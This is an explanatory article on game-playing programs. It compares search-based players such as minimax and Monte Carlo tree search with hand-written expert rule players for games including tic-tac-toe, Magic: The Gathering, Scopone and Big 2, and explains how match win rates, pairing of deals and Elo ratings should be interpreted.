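# Search-based game players against hand-written expert rules: what the comparisons show

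## Three ways for a program to choose a move

Programmers have written programs to play board and card games since the early 1950s, first for draughts and chess and later for Go, backgammon, bridge, poker and many other games. These programs usually play against an opponent with the opposite aim, and they differ in how they choose a move. A *rule-based player* follows conditions and priorities that a person wrote, without simulating future play. A *search-based player* generates possible continuations of the game and compares them. A *learned player* relies on an evaluation of moves or positions learned from data or from games the program played against itself.

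Researchers match these players against one another partly to learn how much looking ahead helps compared with *domain knowledge*, which is information about good play in one particular game, beyond its rules.

### One position, three players

Tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) is simple enough to illustrate all three methods. In the position below, X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn. The numbers mark the empty squares.

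| | | |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | O | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | X |

By symmetry, O has only two different moves, a corner (3 or 7) or a side (2, 4, 6 or 8). A corner loses because if O takes 3, X has to take 7 to block the diagonal, and X then threatens to complete both the left column and the bottom row. O can block only one. A side square leads to a draw because O threatens a line, X must block it, the block makes a new threat, and so on until the board is full.

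Suppose a rule-based player uses the first of these rules that applies: complete a line, block the opponent's line, take the centre, take a corner, take a side. In this position, neither player can complete a line on the next move and the centre is taken, so the fourth rule applies and O loses. A programmer can correct this by adding a rule for this pattern, but that rule will be no use in any other game. With or without it, the list is a *policy*, which specifies a move, or a probability for each move, in every situation.

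Here, a search-based player needs a *simulator* instead of such advice. A simulator is code that applies the rules of the game to list the legal moves in a position and produce the position that follows each one. Six empty squares allow at most 720 orders of play, so a computer can go through all of them and find that the corner loses and the side draws. Search depth is measured in *plies*, where a ply is one move by one player. If O takes the corner, X wins on the fourth ply (O takes 3, X takes 7, O blocks at 4, X wins at 8).

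In a larger game the search has to stop before the end, so it needs an *evaluation function*, a formula that scores an unfinished position. A natural one for tic-tac-toe is the number of lines still open to O minus the number still open to X. One ply ahead, it gives the corner +1 and the side 0. Two plies ahead, after X's best reply, the scores are 0 and −1. Both times the formula favours the corner, which loses. The formula is a sensible measure of general prospects, but the corner loses to a specific sequence of forced moves that only a deeper search finds.

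A well-known early example of the learned player is MENACE, which Michie (1963) described in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*. It had one matchbox for each of the 287 essentially different positions that the opening player can meet. Each box held coloured beads, with one colour for each available square. To get a move, the operator shook the box for the current position and read the colour of the bead that rolled to the front. After a defeat, the operator removed the beads that had determined the moves. After a draw, the operator added one bead of the same colour to each box used, and after a win, three.

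MENACE always moved first, but in Michie's computer simulation either side could learn, and when both did, they reached near-expert play after a few hundred games. A learned policy depends on the opponents it trained against. A box for the position above would hold beads of two colours, one for the corner and one for the side. The corner beads would run out against an opponent who knows the trap, but if the opponent moves at random, the corner wins more often than it loses, so its beads would multiply too.

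### Looking ahead: minimax and playouts

The standard way to compare continuations when both players can see everything is *minimax*. The program assumes that it will pick the highest score available on its own turns and that the opponent will pick the lowest on theirs. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, gives a tree with three moves, three replies to each, and an evaluation of the nine resulting positions:

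| Move | Scores after each of the three replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

The value of each move is the lowest number in its row, because the opponent chooses the reply. The program picks the move with the highest value, which is B, with a value of 2. A competent opponent would not allow the 6s in the other rows. A program that averaged over the replies would play C, which has a mean of 4, but a good opponent would choose the reply that scores 1. For a deeper tree, the program repeats this calculation from the last ply back to the first, taking the highest and lowest values in turn.

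Minimax requires a score for the position at the end of each branch, and for some games nobody has found a good formula for calculating it. Go was the famous example for decades. A program can instead use a *playout* (or rollout), in which it simulates the game to its end and records who won. In the simplest version, it chooses legal moves at random for both sides. Repeating this many times gives a win rate for each candidate move.

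Random playouts have the same weakness as the average in the table. In the tic-tac-toe position, O wins 53% of random playouts and loses 37% after taking a corner. After taking a side square, O wins 50% and loses 40%. The playouts favour the corner, which is the losing move, because X, playing at random, makes the necessary block only one time in five.

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, largely fixes this by using playouts to guide a search. The program builds a tree of moves step by step. It chooses where to start each playout with a formula that uses the results so far and balances promising moves against neglected ones. In the example, X's block at 7 soon has the best record among X's replies, so more of the later playouts pass through it and the average for O's corner move falls. The extent of the correction depends on the *simulation budget*, the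 number of playouts or the time allowed for one move. According to Plaat, a typical search runs 1,000 to 10,000 rounds.

### Hidden information and chance

Everything so far assumed that both players see the whole board. Games like this, including chess, Go and tic-tac-toe, are called *open-information* games. In a *hidden-information* game, at least one player can't see the full state of the game, as in most card games.

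Tic-tac-toe has a hidden version too, called phantom tic-tac-toe. Under the rules in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012), neither player sees the other's marks. A player who tries an occupied square learns that the attempt failed and keeps trying until one succeeds. The opponent isn't told how many attempts it took.

In the same position under these rules, O knows about the mark in the centre and knows that X has two marks somewhere among the other eight squares, which leaves 28 possible boards. If O now tries square 9 and fails, seven remain. These boards form an *information set*, the set of all game states that a player cannot distinguish using what they have seen. The player has to choose a move without knowing which board in the set is the true one. *Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2024) applies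 the same definition to a chess variant in which players get only partial observations of the enemy pieces.

As a result, a policy can no longer assign a move to each position, only to each information set, so O must treat all 28 boards alike. Ordinary minimax does not apply directly because it would choose a different move for each board. A common workaround, called *determinization*, is to guess the hidden part and search as if the guess were true.

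Hiding the opponent's moves also makes a game larger. Ordinary tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions, while *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) reports about 500,000 information states, the situations a player can tell apart, for the phantom version.

Chance is separate from hidden information. Backgammon has dice, but both players see the whole position, and a search can handle the dice by averaging over the possible rolls. Phantom tic-tac-toe has no luck in its rules, but much of the position is hidden from each player. Card games such as poker, Gin Rummy and Magic: The Gathering usually have both chance and hidden information, because the deck is shuffled and each player conceals a hand.

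Kuhn poker, which the game theorist Harold Kuhn devised in 1950, is about the smallest example of a game with hidden information. The deck has a king, a queen and a jack, each of two players gets one card, and there is one round of betting. Before any betting, a player who holds the queen faces an information set of two states, since the opponent holds either the king or the jack. A player who bet only with the king would reveal it with every bet. Good policies in such games therefore often assign probabilities to actions, so that the same hand does not always lead to the same action.

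### Where knowledge enters a player

The division between "search" and "knowledge" programs was already hard to maintain in the earliest detailed design for a chess program. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) distinguished two strategies. A *type A* program examines every legal move, every reply, and so on to a fixed depth, then applies minimax. A *type B* program examines only selected moves and follows forcing lines further than quiet ones.

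Shannon calculated that a type A program would take too long to choose a move. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so three moves by each side lead to roughly a billion positions. Even at one microsecond per position, which he thought very optimistic, the program would need more than 16 minutes for a single move. By comparison, a chess master in an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had considered 44 positions in all.

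Choosing which moves to examine takes knowledge of chess. Shannon proposed a function that would rate whether each move was worth exploring, with high values for checks, captures and attacks. He warned that it must not throw out moves that merely look bad, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, since these are often very strong. A second function would determine when a position was quiet enough to score.

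Type A also relies on human knowledge, which is summarized in the weights of its evaluation function. Shannon's example gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with deductions for weak pawns and a small bonus for mobility. Without these weights, the program would have only its simulator and would make random legal moves. Shannon played a few games against that strategy and could usually give checkmate in four or five moves.

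Most early chess programs were type B, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy*. Alex Bernstein's program kept only seven moves at each of four plies, giving 2,401 lines of play instead of the 810,000 in a full search with 30 moves per position. Programs that examined every move took over in the early 1970s, and most current programs are closer to type A with some selection mixed in. Selection saves time only if the knowledge behind it is good. UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) place Alan Turing's hand-simulated program of 1951 at the selective extreme because it expanded only lines with captures. It lost to a weak player.

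Domain knowledge can enter a search-based player through the choice of moves to examine, the decision where to stop, and the evaluation function. In MCTS, it can also enter through the playouts. Plaat notes that most Go programs improved on random playouts with small stored patterns and other fast rules of thumb. Such rules can have a large effect. If both simulated players in the tic-tac-toe example follow just the first two rules of the list above (complete a line, otherwise block), every playout after the corner ends in defeat for O and every playout after a side square ends in a draw. One playout of each move is then enough to find the right one, while purely random playouts without a tree would favor the wrong move no matter how many were run.

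A rule-based player's knowledge consists of the conditions in its rules and the order in which they are checked. Some of these rules include look-ahead. "Block the opponent's line", for instance, replaces a two-ply search that the programmer carried out in advance. Learned players get less knowledge from their makers, but rarely none. Michie, for example, decided that rotated and reflected positions should share a box, and he set the rewards for a win and a draw.

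So programs differ in how much they rely on search and how much on knowledge, and pure cases are mostly confined to small games. Full search solves tic-tac-toe without any expert advice. Nim, in which players take matches from piles, is at the other extreme. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win. A program with this rule needs to look only one ply ahead to play perfectly.

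No such rule is known for chess, and Shannon expected there never would be one. He recommended a mixture that relied on the computer's speed, adding that "a little selection goes a long way". He also sketched a third strategy, closer to how masters play, in which the program would recognise hundreds or thousands of standard situations and take its candidate moves from them. He thought this would be much more efficient but hard to program. A human reader of a chess book can grasp a general idea from one or two examples, but someone has to define each situation exactly for a computer, with all its limits and special cases.

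## How a hand-written expert player is built

Five rules are almost enough for tic-tac-toe, but a card game takes dozens, and much of the work is deciding what the program should do when several rules apply or none does. *Survey of Artificial Intelligence for Card Games* (Niklaus, Alberti and colleagues, 2019) describes the typical result as a series of if-then-else statements, in effect a hand-written decision tree. Its examples include players for Magic: The Gathering, 7 Wonders, Hanabi and Spades. Many of these programs exist as *baselines*, fixed opponents against which researchers measure other players. Their rules vary a lot in quality, so how much a win over a baseline shows depends on how good its rules are.

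### Lists, procedures and formulas

The simplest form is an ordered list of rules, like the one for tic-tac-toe. Some rules pick a move, while others only eliminate moves and leave the choice among the rest to rules further down the list.

Many games require several kinds of decision in one turn, and programmers usually write a separate procedure for each. This keeps each procedure short and easy to test, but the procedures can produce conflicting decisions.

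With a scoring formula, the program computes a number for every legal move from a few features, using weights that a person set by hand, and plays the move with the best number. This resembles an evaluation function, except that the program applies it directly to the moves and does no search. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, prints a complete formula for Big 2, a four-player game in which everyone starts with 13 cards, the first to get rid of them wins, and the 2 is the highest rank. Lower scores are better:

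| Feature of the move | Effect on its score |
|---|---|
| Wins the game at once | −1000, and nothing else counts |
| Each card played | −4 |
| Each step of rank, for each card played | +0.8 |
| Each 2 played | +10 early, +5 in the middle |
| Breaks up a pair or triple | +8 early, +4 in the middle |
| Breaks up a possible five-card hand | +20 early, +8 in the middle, +4 late |
| Each low single card left without a partner | +6 |

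"Early" means more than ten cards in hand, "middle" six to ten, and "late" five or fewer. The weights set how much each factor counts relative to the others. For example, getting rid of one more card counts in a play's favor as much as five steps of rank, and leaving a stray low card counts against it as much as seven and a half steps.

Patwa's formula has three more terms, but they can't change which move scores highest because each applies equally to every move that doesn't win immediately. The formula subtracts 10 late in the game, subtracts another 10 late in the game if the cards to beat are very strong, and adds 25 if those cards are four of a kind or a straight flush. A programmer may never notice that a sensible-sounding term has no effect, because the program still plays reasonably well. A player that Patwa trained won 58.2% of its games against three copies of a simpler program,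 which always plays its weakest legal combination, but only 37.1% against three copies of the formula. An equally strong player would win 25%.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Strategy books for old games already give their advice as rules, which does part of the programmer's work. For newer games, programmers often ask a strong player. In a few cases they can calculate the right play. The rule for Nim covers the whole game, but an exact solution to a smaller part of a game is also useful. For example, the Gin Rummy expert in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) checks every way of arranging a hand to find the one with the fewest unmatched points, and uses three fixed rules for everything else.

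Expert rules can also come from an existing program. In *Inner-Learning*, Edelkamp (2026) started from a strong program for Skat, a German three-player card game in which each trick reveals something about the hidden cards. The original programmers had encoded what can be deduced from each card played, but scattered it through the code as low-level operations on card sets. Edelkamp automatically extracted these deductions and restated them all in the form "this player cannot hold any card in that set." For instance, a player who fails to follow suit has no more cards of that suit. If two players are both out of a suit, the third must have whatever is left of it.

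Edelkamp then added mirror images of existing rules and more rules from an expert strategy document, bringing the total to 139. The rules narrow down the possible deals that the program then searches, rather than choosing a card to play, so this is expert knowledge used inside a search-based player. In self-play tests, the new version won 85.84% of its games, compared with 84.65% for the original. That is a small gain for so many rules, although the original already had many of them.

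### Attacking, blocking and playing cards in Magic

Magic: The Gathering is a card game in which two players duel with decks they build from thousands of different cards. In *Ensemble Determinization in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Cowling, Ward and Powley (2012) needed opponents for their search programs and simplified the game to two types of card. *Lands* supply mana, and a player can play one per turn. *Creatures* fight, and players spend mana to play them. A creature written as 4/4(5) has power 4 (the damage it deals) and toughness 4 (the damage that kills it), and takes 5 mana to play. A player whose life total falls to zero loses.

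On each turn, the active player draws a card and chooses which creatures attack. The opponent then assigns blockers. Each blocker can block only one attacker, but several can block the same one. In that case, the attacker's owner divides its damage among them. Unblocked attackers reduce the defender's life by their power. A creature that has attacked cannot block on the opponent's next turn. After combat, the active player can play a land and cast new creatures.

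The hand-written expert player makes three decisions. Cowling and colleagues wrote a procedure for each, with help from a strong Magic player on the first two. None of the procedures simulates later turns.

The attacking procedure begins with the clear cases. It sends every creature if the opponent has no blockers, or too few to prevent lethal damage. Next it works out how many creatures must stay behind to survive the counterattack, and it counts those it can afford to buy after the fight as future defenders. If it can spare none, nobody attacks. If even a full defence would fail, everybody attacks, in the hope that the opponent blocks badly. In all other cases the procedure goes through the creatures from strongest to weakest, up to the number it can spare, and sends each one unless it finds a reason not to:

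- some group of blockers could kill the creature without losing anything;
- some group could kill it and lose only one creature, which costs less than the attacker;
- the creature could stay home and, on the next turn, block and kill something more expensive.

The blocking procedure also takes the attackers from strongest to weakest. For each one it tries the following options and settles on the first that is available:

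1. a group of blockers that kills the attacker and survives intact;
2. a single blocker that kills the attacker and costs less, even if it dies;
3. a pair that kills the attacker and loses at most one of the two, which must not cost more than the attacker;
4. a single blocker that survives without killing the attacker;
5. if the player would otherwise lose the game, the cheapest group that kills the attacker or, failing that, the cheapest creature available, which dies to absorb the damage.

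In the paper's example, a 4/4(5) attacks a player who has a 2/2(2) and a 2/3(3). The first option fails because 4 damage would kill either blocker. The second fails because neither blocker can deal 4 damage alone. The third works because the two blockers together deal 2 + 2 = 4 damage, which kills the attacker, while killing both of them would take 2 + 3 = 5 damage, one more than the attacker deals. The defender trades a creature that cost 2 or 3 mana for one that cost 5.

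The result changes if the defender has two 2/2(2)s. The attacker's 4 damage now kills both, so the third and fourth options are out. Unless its life is at stake, the player takes 4 damage rather than trade two creatures together worth 4 mana for one worth 5. That may or may not be good play, but the player makes the same choice at 20 life and at 6.

The attacking and blocking procedures also give conflicting results for the original example. As printed, the attacking procedure checks only for blocks in which the attacker could kill at most one of the blockers. Here the attacker could kill either blocker, though not both, so the check does not flag this block. If its own life were not in danger, the expert player would therefore attack with its 4/4(5), even though its own blocking rules would use the same pair of blockers to kill that attacker.

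The procedure for playing cards is much shorter. The player puts down a land if it has one, then keeps casting whichever creature uses the most of its remaining mana. With 5 mana and creatures that need 4, 3 and 2, it casts the first and wastes 1 mana, although casting the other two would have used all 5.

Cowling and colleagues tested the expert's rules by matching it against a weakened version of itself. The weakened player tosses a coin to decide whether each possible attacker attacks, assigns its blockers at random and plays creatures in random order, though like the expert it keeps playing them until it lacks the mana for another. The expert won 63.7% of 10,000 games (±0.94 percentage points), so its rules clearly help. The weakened player still won more than a third of the games, partly through luck with the cards and probably also because spending as much mana as possible each turn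 is a large part of sensible play in this simplified game, and both players do that.

The expert also played 114 games against seven people, six of whom rated themselves as strong (they won local events and could compete regionally or nationally). It won 48 games (42.1%), with 27 wins in 58 games when it moved first and 21 in 56 when it moved second. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 51%. That is still a respectable record for three short procedures, and few baselines in this field have been tested against people.

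The human players thought that the program generally made good decisions but was a little too cautious and let them win games they should have lost. The attacking rules may explain this, because they compare each attacker with all the blockers even though each blocker can stop only one attacker. If the program has five 3/3 creatures, the opponent has a single 5/5, and both have 20 life, the program doesn't attack with any of its creatures because the 5/5 could kill any one of them and survive. If all five attacked, the program would lose at most one creature and deal at least 12 damage.

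### Three players from the Scopone books

Scopone is an Italian card game for two teams of two, played with a 40-card deck, and partners may not talk. Each player gets nine cards, and the other four lie face up on the table. A card captures a table card of the same rank or, if there is none, several cards that add up to its value. A team earns one point each for capturing the most cards, the most cards in the suit of coins, and the seven of coins, and for the highest *primiera*, which is the total score of a team's best card in each suit, with sevens scoring highest. A capture that clears the table is a *scopa* and earns another point.

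Di Palma and Lanzi built three rule-based Scopone players in *Traditional Wisdom and Monte Carlo Tree Search Face-to-Face* (2018). The first, Greedy, plays like someone who has just learned the rules. It starts by ruling out any move that would let an opponent clear the table with a card Greedy hasn't located, unless it has no other move. It then makes the most valuable capture it can or, if it can't capture, plays its least valuable card. Di Palma's earlier thesis, *Monte Carlo tree search algorithms applied to the card game Scopone* (2014), lists the card values: 139 for the seven of coins, 29 for the other sevens, 20 to 28 for the remaining coins, and 10 to 18 for everything else.

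The second player, Chitarrella-Saracino, follows the 44 rules of Chitarrella, whose book supposedly dates from 1750, and the most important of 110 pieces of advice by Saracino, a professional bridge player. The central idea is that the dealer's team should try to keep an even number of each rank in play, and the other team should try to make the numbers odd. Each rank has four cards, so they leave play in pairs as long as cards capture only their equals. This favours the dealer's team, because the dealer always plays last. When a 5 captures a 3 and a 2, it leaves an odd number of all three ranks in play. Following this advice requires remembering which cards have been played, which is hard for a person but trivial for a program.

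Other rules concern what playing a card reveals about a player's hand. A player who has to put down a card without capturing should choose from a rank they hold two of. If an opponent captures that card, the player's partner should play a third card of the same rank when possible, since only the first player can then capture it. The program also uses this convention to guess at hidden cards. When any player puts down a card without capturing, the program assumes that player probably has another of the same rank.

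Chitarrella and Saracino wrote their books for readers with judgement and, according to Di Palma, never ranked their rules, although several often apply in the same situation. To turn the books into a program, Di Palma had to invent an order that seemed to fit their advice. Rules about the last few cards come first, followed by rules about sevens, attempts to set up a run of captures, and precautions against the opponents doing the same or clearing the table. The rule about pairs, which the thesis calls fundamental, comes after all of these.

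The third player, Cicuti-Guardamagna, adds 13 rules from a later book, all about the sevens. It tries these first and falls back on the second player if they don't determine the move. The newer rules sometimes conflict with the older ones. For example, when the dealer's partner holds two sevens and another is on the table, the older rules allow the partner to take it only with a seven, while the newer ones require taking it in any way possible, including as part of a sum.

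Di Palma and Lanzi ran a tournament on 1,000 random deals, with each pair of strategies playing every deal from both sides of the table. Overall, Chitarrella-Saracino won 44.4% of its matches, Cicuti-Guardamagna 44.0% and Greedy 39.8%. These totals include matches in which a strategy played against itself, which pull the figures together. The direct results, averaged over the two seatings, are clearer:

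| Match | First wins | Second wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chitarrella-Saracino v. Greedy | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| Cicuti-Guardamagna v. Greedy | 46% | 40% | 14% |
| Chitarrella-Saracino v. Cicuti-Guardamagna | 43% | 43% | 14% |

The extra rules about sevens did not improve the player's results. The player that has them did slightly worse against the beginner, but with 1,000 matches per seating, each win rate is uncertain by about three points, so that difference could be chance. Di Palma and Lanzi suggest that the older rules already handle the sevens well enough. The new rules may also be sound but have too high a priority, since the programmer chose to let them override all the others. The tournament results don't show which explanation is right.

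Generations of published advice gave the expert players an advantage of only about ten percentage points over the beginner, a program that takes valuable cards and avoids letting its opponents clear the table. When Chitarrella-Saracino played against itself, the dealer's side won 46.6% of games and the other side won 38.7%, so the advantage from seating was nearly as large.

A small test with amateur players also found no clear difference between the two strategies. Each person played with one program as a partner against two others, and all three programs used the same strategy. People won 10 of 21 matches against Greedy and 9 of 21 against Chitarrella-Saracino.

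### Where the rules run out

A rule-based player always makes some legal move, even in a situation its author never considered. Most rule lists end in a default, which the program uses without any sign that a rule is missing. In the Magic player, the third blocking option covers only pairs of blockers. If a 5/5(6) attacks a player with three 2/3(3)s, the three could together kill it and lose only one creature. Two of them can't kill it, so the program doesn't block and takes 5 damage.

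Conflicts between rules can do more harm. The Magic player looks for good trades before it considers survival. Suppose it has 3 life left, a 4/4(5) and a 3/3(4) attack, and the blockers are again a 2/2(2) and a 2/3(3). One blocker for each attacker would stop all the damage. But the program considers the 4/4 first, finds that blocking it with both creatures is a good trade, and assigns them both to it. The unblocked 3/3 then deals 3 damage, and the player loses because of the order of the rules, although each rule is reasonable by itself.

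Patwa's Big 2 player has a similar problem. After scoring its moves, it passes whenever the cards to beat are four of a kind or a straight flush. The rule is meant to save strong cards, but as printed it comes last and makes no exception for a move that would win the game. If the player's last five cards could beat the four of a kind, it would pass instead of playing them and winning.

Plain mistakes are also hard to spot. Cowling and colleagues print a formula for the number of attackers that a player must block to stay alive. Against five attackers of power 4, a player with 5 life must block four, but the formula gives two. The error may be only in the paper, not in the program. Edelkamp found errors in a working program when he compared his restated Skat rules with the original code. The two matched in 965 of 1,000 games, and he traced the differences to three bugs in the original. A rule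 that misfires a few times in a hundred games is unlikely to change the win rate enough for anyone to notice.

Other rules hold only if the opponents behave as expected. A Skat player who fails to follow suit certainly has no cards of that suit, but Edelkamp's program also assumes that whoever declares a trump suit holds at least four trumps. This is sound practice, but the rules of the game don't require it. If someone declared with three, the program would exclude the true deal from its guesses. The Scopone player's guess about second copies has the same weakness, because opponents who haven't read the books will put down single cards. *AI Agents for the Dhumbal Card Game* (2025) says more generally that rule-based players often struggle when a game requires them to model the opponent or adjust their risks.

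In games where players bring their own decks, rules can depend on the deck as well. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games*, built a test environment for Magic with five tournament-style decks, including the spells that Cowling and colleagues left out. They wrote a separate script for each deck, with its own settings for how many lands an opening hand needs and how aggressively to attack. The script for the slow, defensive Azorius deck, for example, turns more defensive at 8 life. They also let a player that makes random legal moves use each deck against the same pool of opponents:

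| Deck | Style | Script wins | Random player wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mono-Red Aggro | fast attack | 78.3% | 34.4% |
| Boros Convoke | many small creatures | 67.8% | 37.2% |
| Dimir Midrange | disruption and strong creatures | 29.4% | 27.2% |
| Domain Ramp | builds up mana for expensive cards | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Azorius Control | counters and removes threats | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Part of this spread comes from the decks, since random play also does much better with some than with others. The difference between the two columns is a better measure of what the script contributes. It is 44 points for Mono-Red, 31 for Boros, 12 for Ramp, 2 for Dimir and 0 for Azorius. The samples were small, and the interval for the Mono-Red script alone runs from 66% to 91%, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap between 44 points and 0.

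A fast red deck is easy to script because "play creatures and attack" is a fair summary of how to use it. A control deck wins by waiting, by countering the right spell and letting the others through, and by holding a card that destroys every creature until it will do the most damage. The value of each of these moves depends on what the opponent may do next, which is hard to express as a fixed condition. Poor results can be the fault of the script rather than the cards. With the Dimir deck, a learned player won 52.2% of its games, while the script won 29.4%. With the Ramp deck, the same learning method won 20.6%, hardly better than the script.

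## How matches are run and what a win rate can show

A single game between two programs shows little, because the better player can get bad cards or lose a close race by chance. Researchers therefore run hundreds or thousands of games and report a win rate. The meaning of that rate depends on how they arranged the games, how many they ran, and which opponent they chose.

### Playing each deal twice

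The simplest way to reduce luck in a card game is to play every deal twice, with the players swapping seats. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) gives an example from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2017. Alice, in seat 1, gets the ace and king of spades, and Bob, in seat 2, gets the 2 and 7 of hearts. They play again with the deck in the same order, but Bob now has seat 1 and the strong hand. Alice's score depends on how much more she won than Bob did with the same cards.

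Two programs can replay a deal with sides swapped because a programmer can clear the programs' memory between the two hands. A person would remember the cards. Matches against people therefore use two people in separate rooms, who play opposite sides of the same deals, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021).

Exchanging seats also cancels any advantage of moving first. Four players can sit in 24 different orders, and using only one of them can change the ranking. In *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of a champion Mahjong program play 557,056 games against one another. The first seat won 26.19% of the games and the last seat 22.45%. They then ranked four different programs. One program came third when the four played every deal in all 24 orders, but fourth when the order was fixed and it sat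 last.

How much pairing helps depends on the game. In *Seeding for Success*, Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025) compared 1,000 separate deals with 500 deals played twice. In ten of eleven games, pairing reduced the uncertainty in the win rate by less than a tenth. In poker, it reduced the uncertainty by nearly half, because their version gives players so few chips that a game often lasts one hand, and with some shuffles the same seat wins almost every time. In most of the games, the deal mattered more as the players got stronger, since strong players waste fewer good cards.

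Pairing can reveal small differences between similar programs. *Optimizing αμ* (2021) compares bridge programs on the same 10,000 deals against the same defence and counts only the deals on which their results differ. Suppose there are 400 such deals and program A wins 240 of them. Its 60% win rate is too high to attribute to chance, but A has won only 80 more deals than program B out of 10,000, an advantage of 0.8 percentage points. A reader who sees only the 60% will overestimate the difference.

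In their Magic experiments, Cowling and colleagues also discarded deck orders that clearly favoured one side. This makes each game more informative, but the win rates then apply to balanced deals. With ordinary shuffles, they would probably be closer to 50%.

Poker researchers can also subtract luck from the results afterwards. A method called AIVAT estimates how much each card changed a player's prospects and removes that change from the score. It does the same for the random choices of any player whose policy is known. The poker program described in *DeepStack* (2017) played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 0.492 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a forced bet), with an uncertainty of ±0.220. AIVAT gave almost the same average, 0.486, with an uncertainty of ±0.040. How much luck the method removes depends on how good its estimates are. *AIVAT* (2016) reports that, in a small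 poker game, the method removed almost 99.9% of the random spread in the best case, but only 48% to 75% when one player called or raised at random.

### Random seeds and thinking time

Programs get their shuffles and random playouts from a random number generator, which starts from a number called a *seed*. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so a researcher can repeat a deal by reusing its seed. Goodman and colleagues use one seed for the game's events and others for the players. If the game and the players shared one generator, an extra playout would change all the later cards, and the second game of a pair would no longer have the same deal as the first. The players also must not have access to the game's seed, because a search could use it to predict every draw.

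If neither the game nor the players use random numbers, every game from the same starting position is identical. A thousand games between two such chess programs from the usual position are therefore no more informative than one. Testers can avoid this by starting from different openings.

A search-based player usually gets stronger with a larger simulation budget, so its win rate means little unless the budget is known. Cowling and colleagues gave all their search players 10,000 playouts per decision, but their average time per move ranged from 0.23 to 9.81 seconds. A time limit is a better measure of the computation used, but the number of playouts then varies with the computer and what else is running on it, which makes results harder to reproduce.

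Neither kind of equality makes much sense against a rule-based player, because the rules take almost no time and would not make better decisions with more. Reporting results at several search budgets is more useful. Di Palma and Lanzi, for example, raised the budget of their Scopone search from 4,000 to 32,000 playouts. The search won more games but took an average of 20 seconds per move, which is too slow for playing against people.

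### How many games are enough

If a player wins a proportion p of n games, the usual 95% interval for its true win rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

An interval calculated this way contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 experiments. Near 50%, it looks like this:

| Games | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

Halving the uncertainty in a win rate takes four times as many games. An interval of ±2 points takes about 2,400 games, and even then, a player whose true win rate is 52% has only an even chance of a result that rules out 50%. Comparing two players by their separate win rates against a third takes even more games for the same precision. With 1,000 games each, the uncertainty in the difference is about ±4.4 points.

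Some deals are almost impossible to win, so the chance of winning varies between games. Goodman and colleagues show that the formula still works if every game uses a new deal and ends in a win or a loss. It does not apply to scores, such as chips won, and it usually overstates the uncertainty for paired games.

The formula can also quickly check published results. For their tournament between rule-based Scopone players, Di Palma and Lanzi report intervals of about ±0.4 points, but they played 1,000 matches per seating, which gives ±3 points by the formula. An interval of ±0.4 would take roughly 60,000 matches. The intervals they report for their later search experiments fit the formula.

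### Elo ratings and equal shares

Win rates are awkward to compare when players have met different opponents. The *Elo* scale, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference. If A's rating is D points higher than B's, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. In the other direction, a score of p corresponds to a difference of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% means no difference, 64% means about 100 points, and 80% about 241. The 63.7% that the Magic expert scored against its weakened version is therefore worth about 98 points. Sampling error carries over too, so an even result over 1,000 games leaves an uncertainty of about ±22 points.

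Elo differences add up, so if A is rated 100 points above B and B is rated 100 above C, the formula predicts that A will score 76% against C. This prediction can be wrong if A's style happens to suit C, which readers can't tell from the ratings alone.

This form of Elo compares two sides, and two equally strong players should each win half the games. In a four-player game with one winner, equally strong players should each win 25%. A player can therefore win well over 25% and still lose most of its games, as Patwa's learned Big 2 player did against the scoring formula. Scopone also has four players, but they form two teams, so equally strong teams should each win half of the matches that aren't tied. With 14% ties, that is 43% of all matches.

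### How a comparison can mislead

A weak baseline makes any competent player look good. From the same seat, the Scopone search won 96% of its matches against random play but only 56% against the strongest rule-based player. The first result alone doesn't show whether the search could beat a decent set of rules.

Researchers sometimes tune a program against the same opponent they later test it on. Some settings will then do well because they suit that opponent's habits, and others by luck. Cowling and colleagues tried 12 ways of dividing 10,000 playouts among different guesses at the order of the cards, partly by playing against the expert, and later tested the chosen setting against the same expert. This probably had little effect on their result, because neighbouring settings did about as well and earlier work on another card game had pointed to a similar choice. Di Palma and Lanzi handled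 this better by tuning their search against Greedy, the beginner player, and using the stronger Chitarrella-Saracino rules for the final tournament.

A related problem arises when the search uses the opponent's own rules in its playouts. It can then predict the replies, which no player could do against a stranger. Suppose X searches in tic-tac-toe with playouts in which O follows the original five-rule list, and the real O follows it too. X can take a corner, let O take the centre, take the opposite corner and win every time, because the list then makes O take a losing corner. Against an O who knows the trap, the same moves lead only to a draw. Di Palma and Lanzi saw this problem when they tested playouts based on Greedy, so they replaced Greedy as the opponent with a search that used random playouts. Playouts with the opponent's own rules do not always help, however. In the Magic experiments,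 they did worse against the expert than playouts with the weakened rules.

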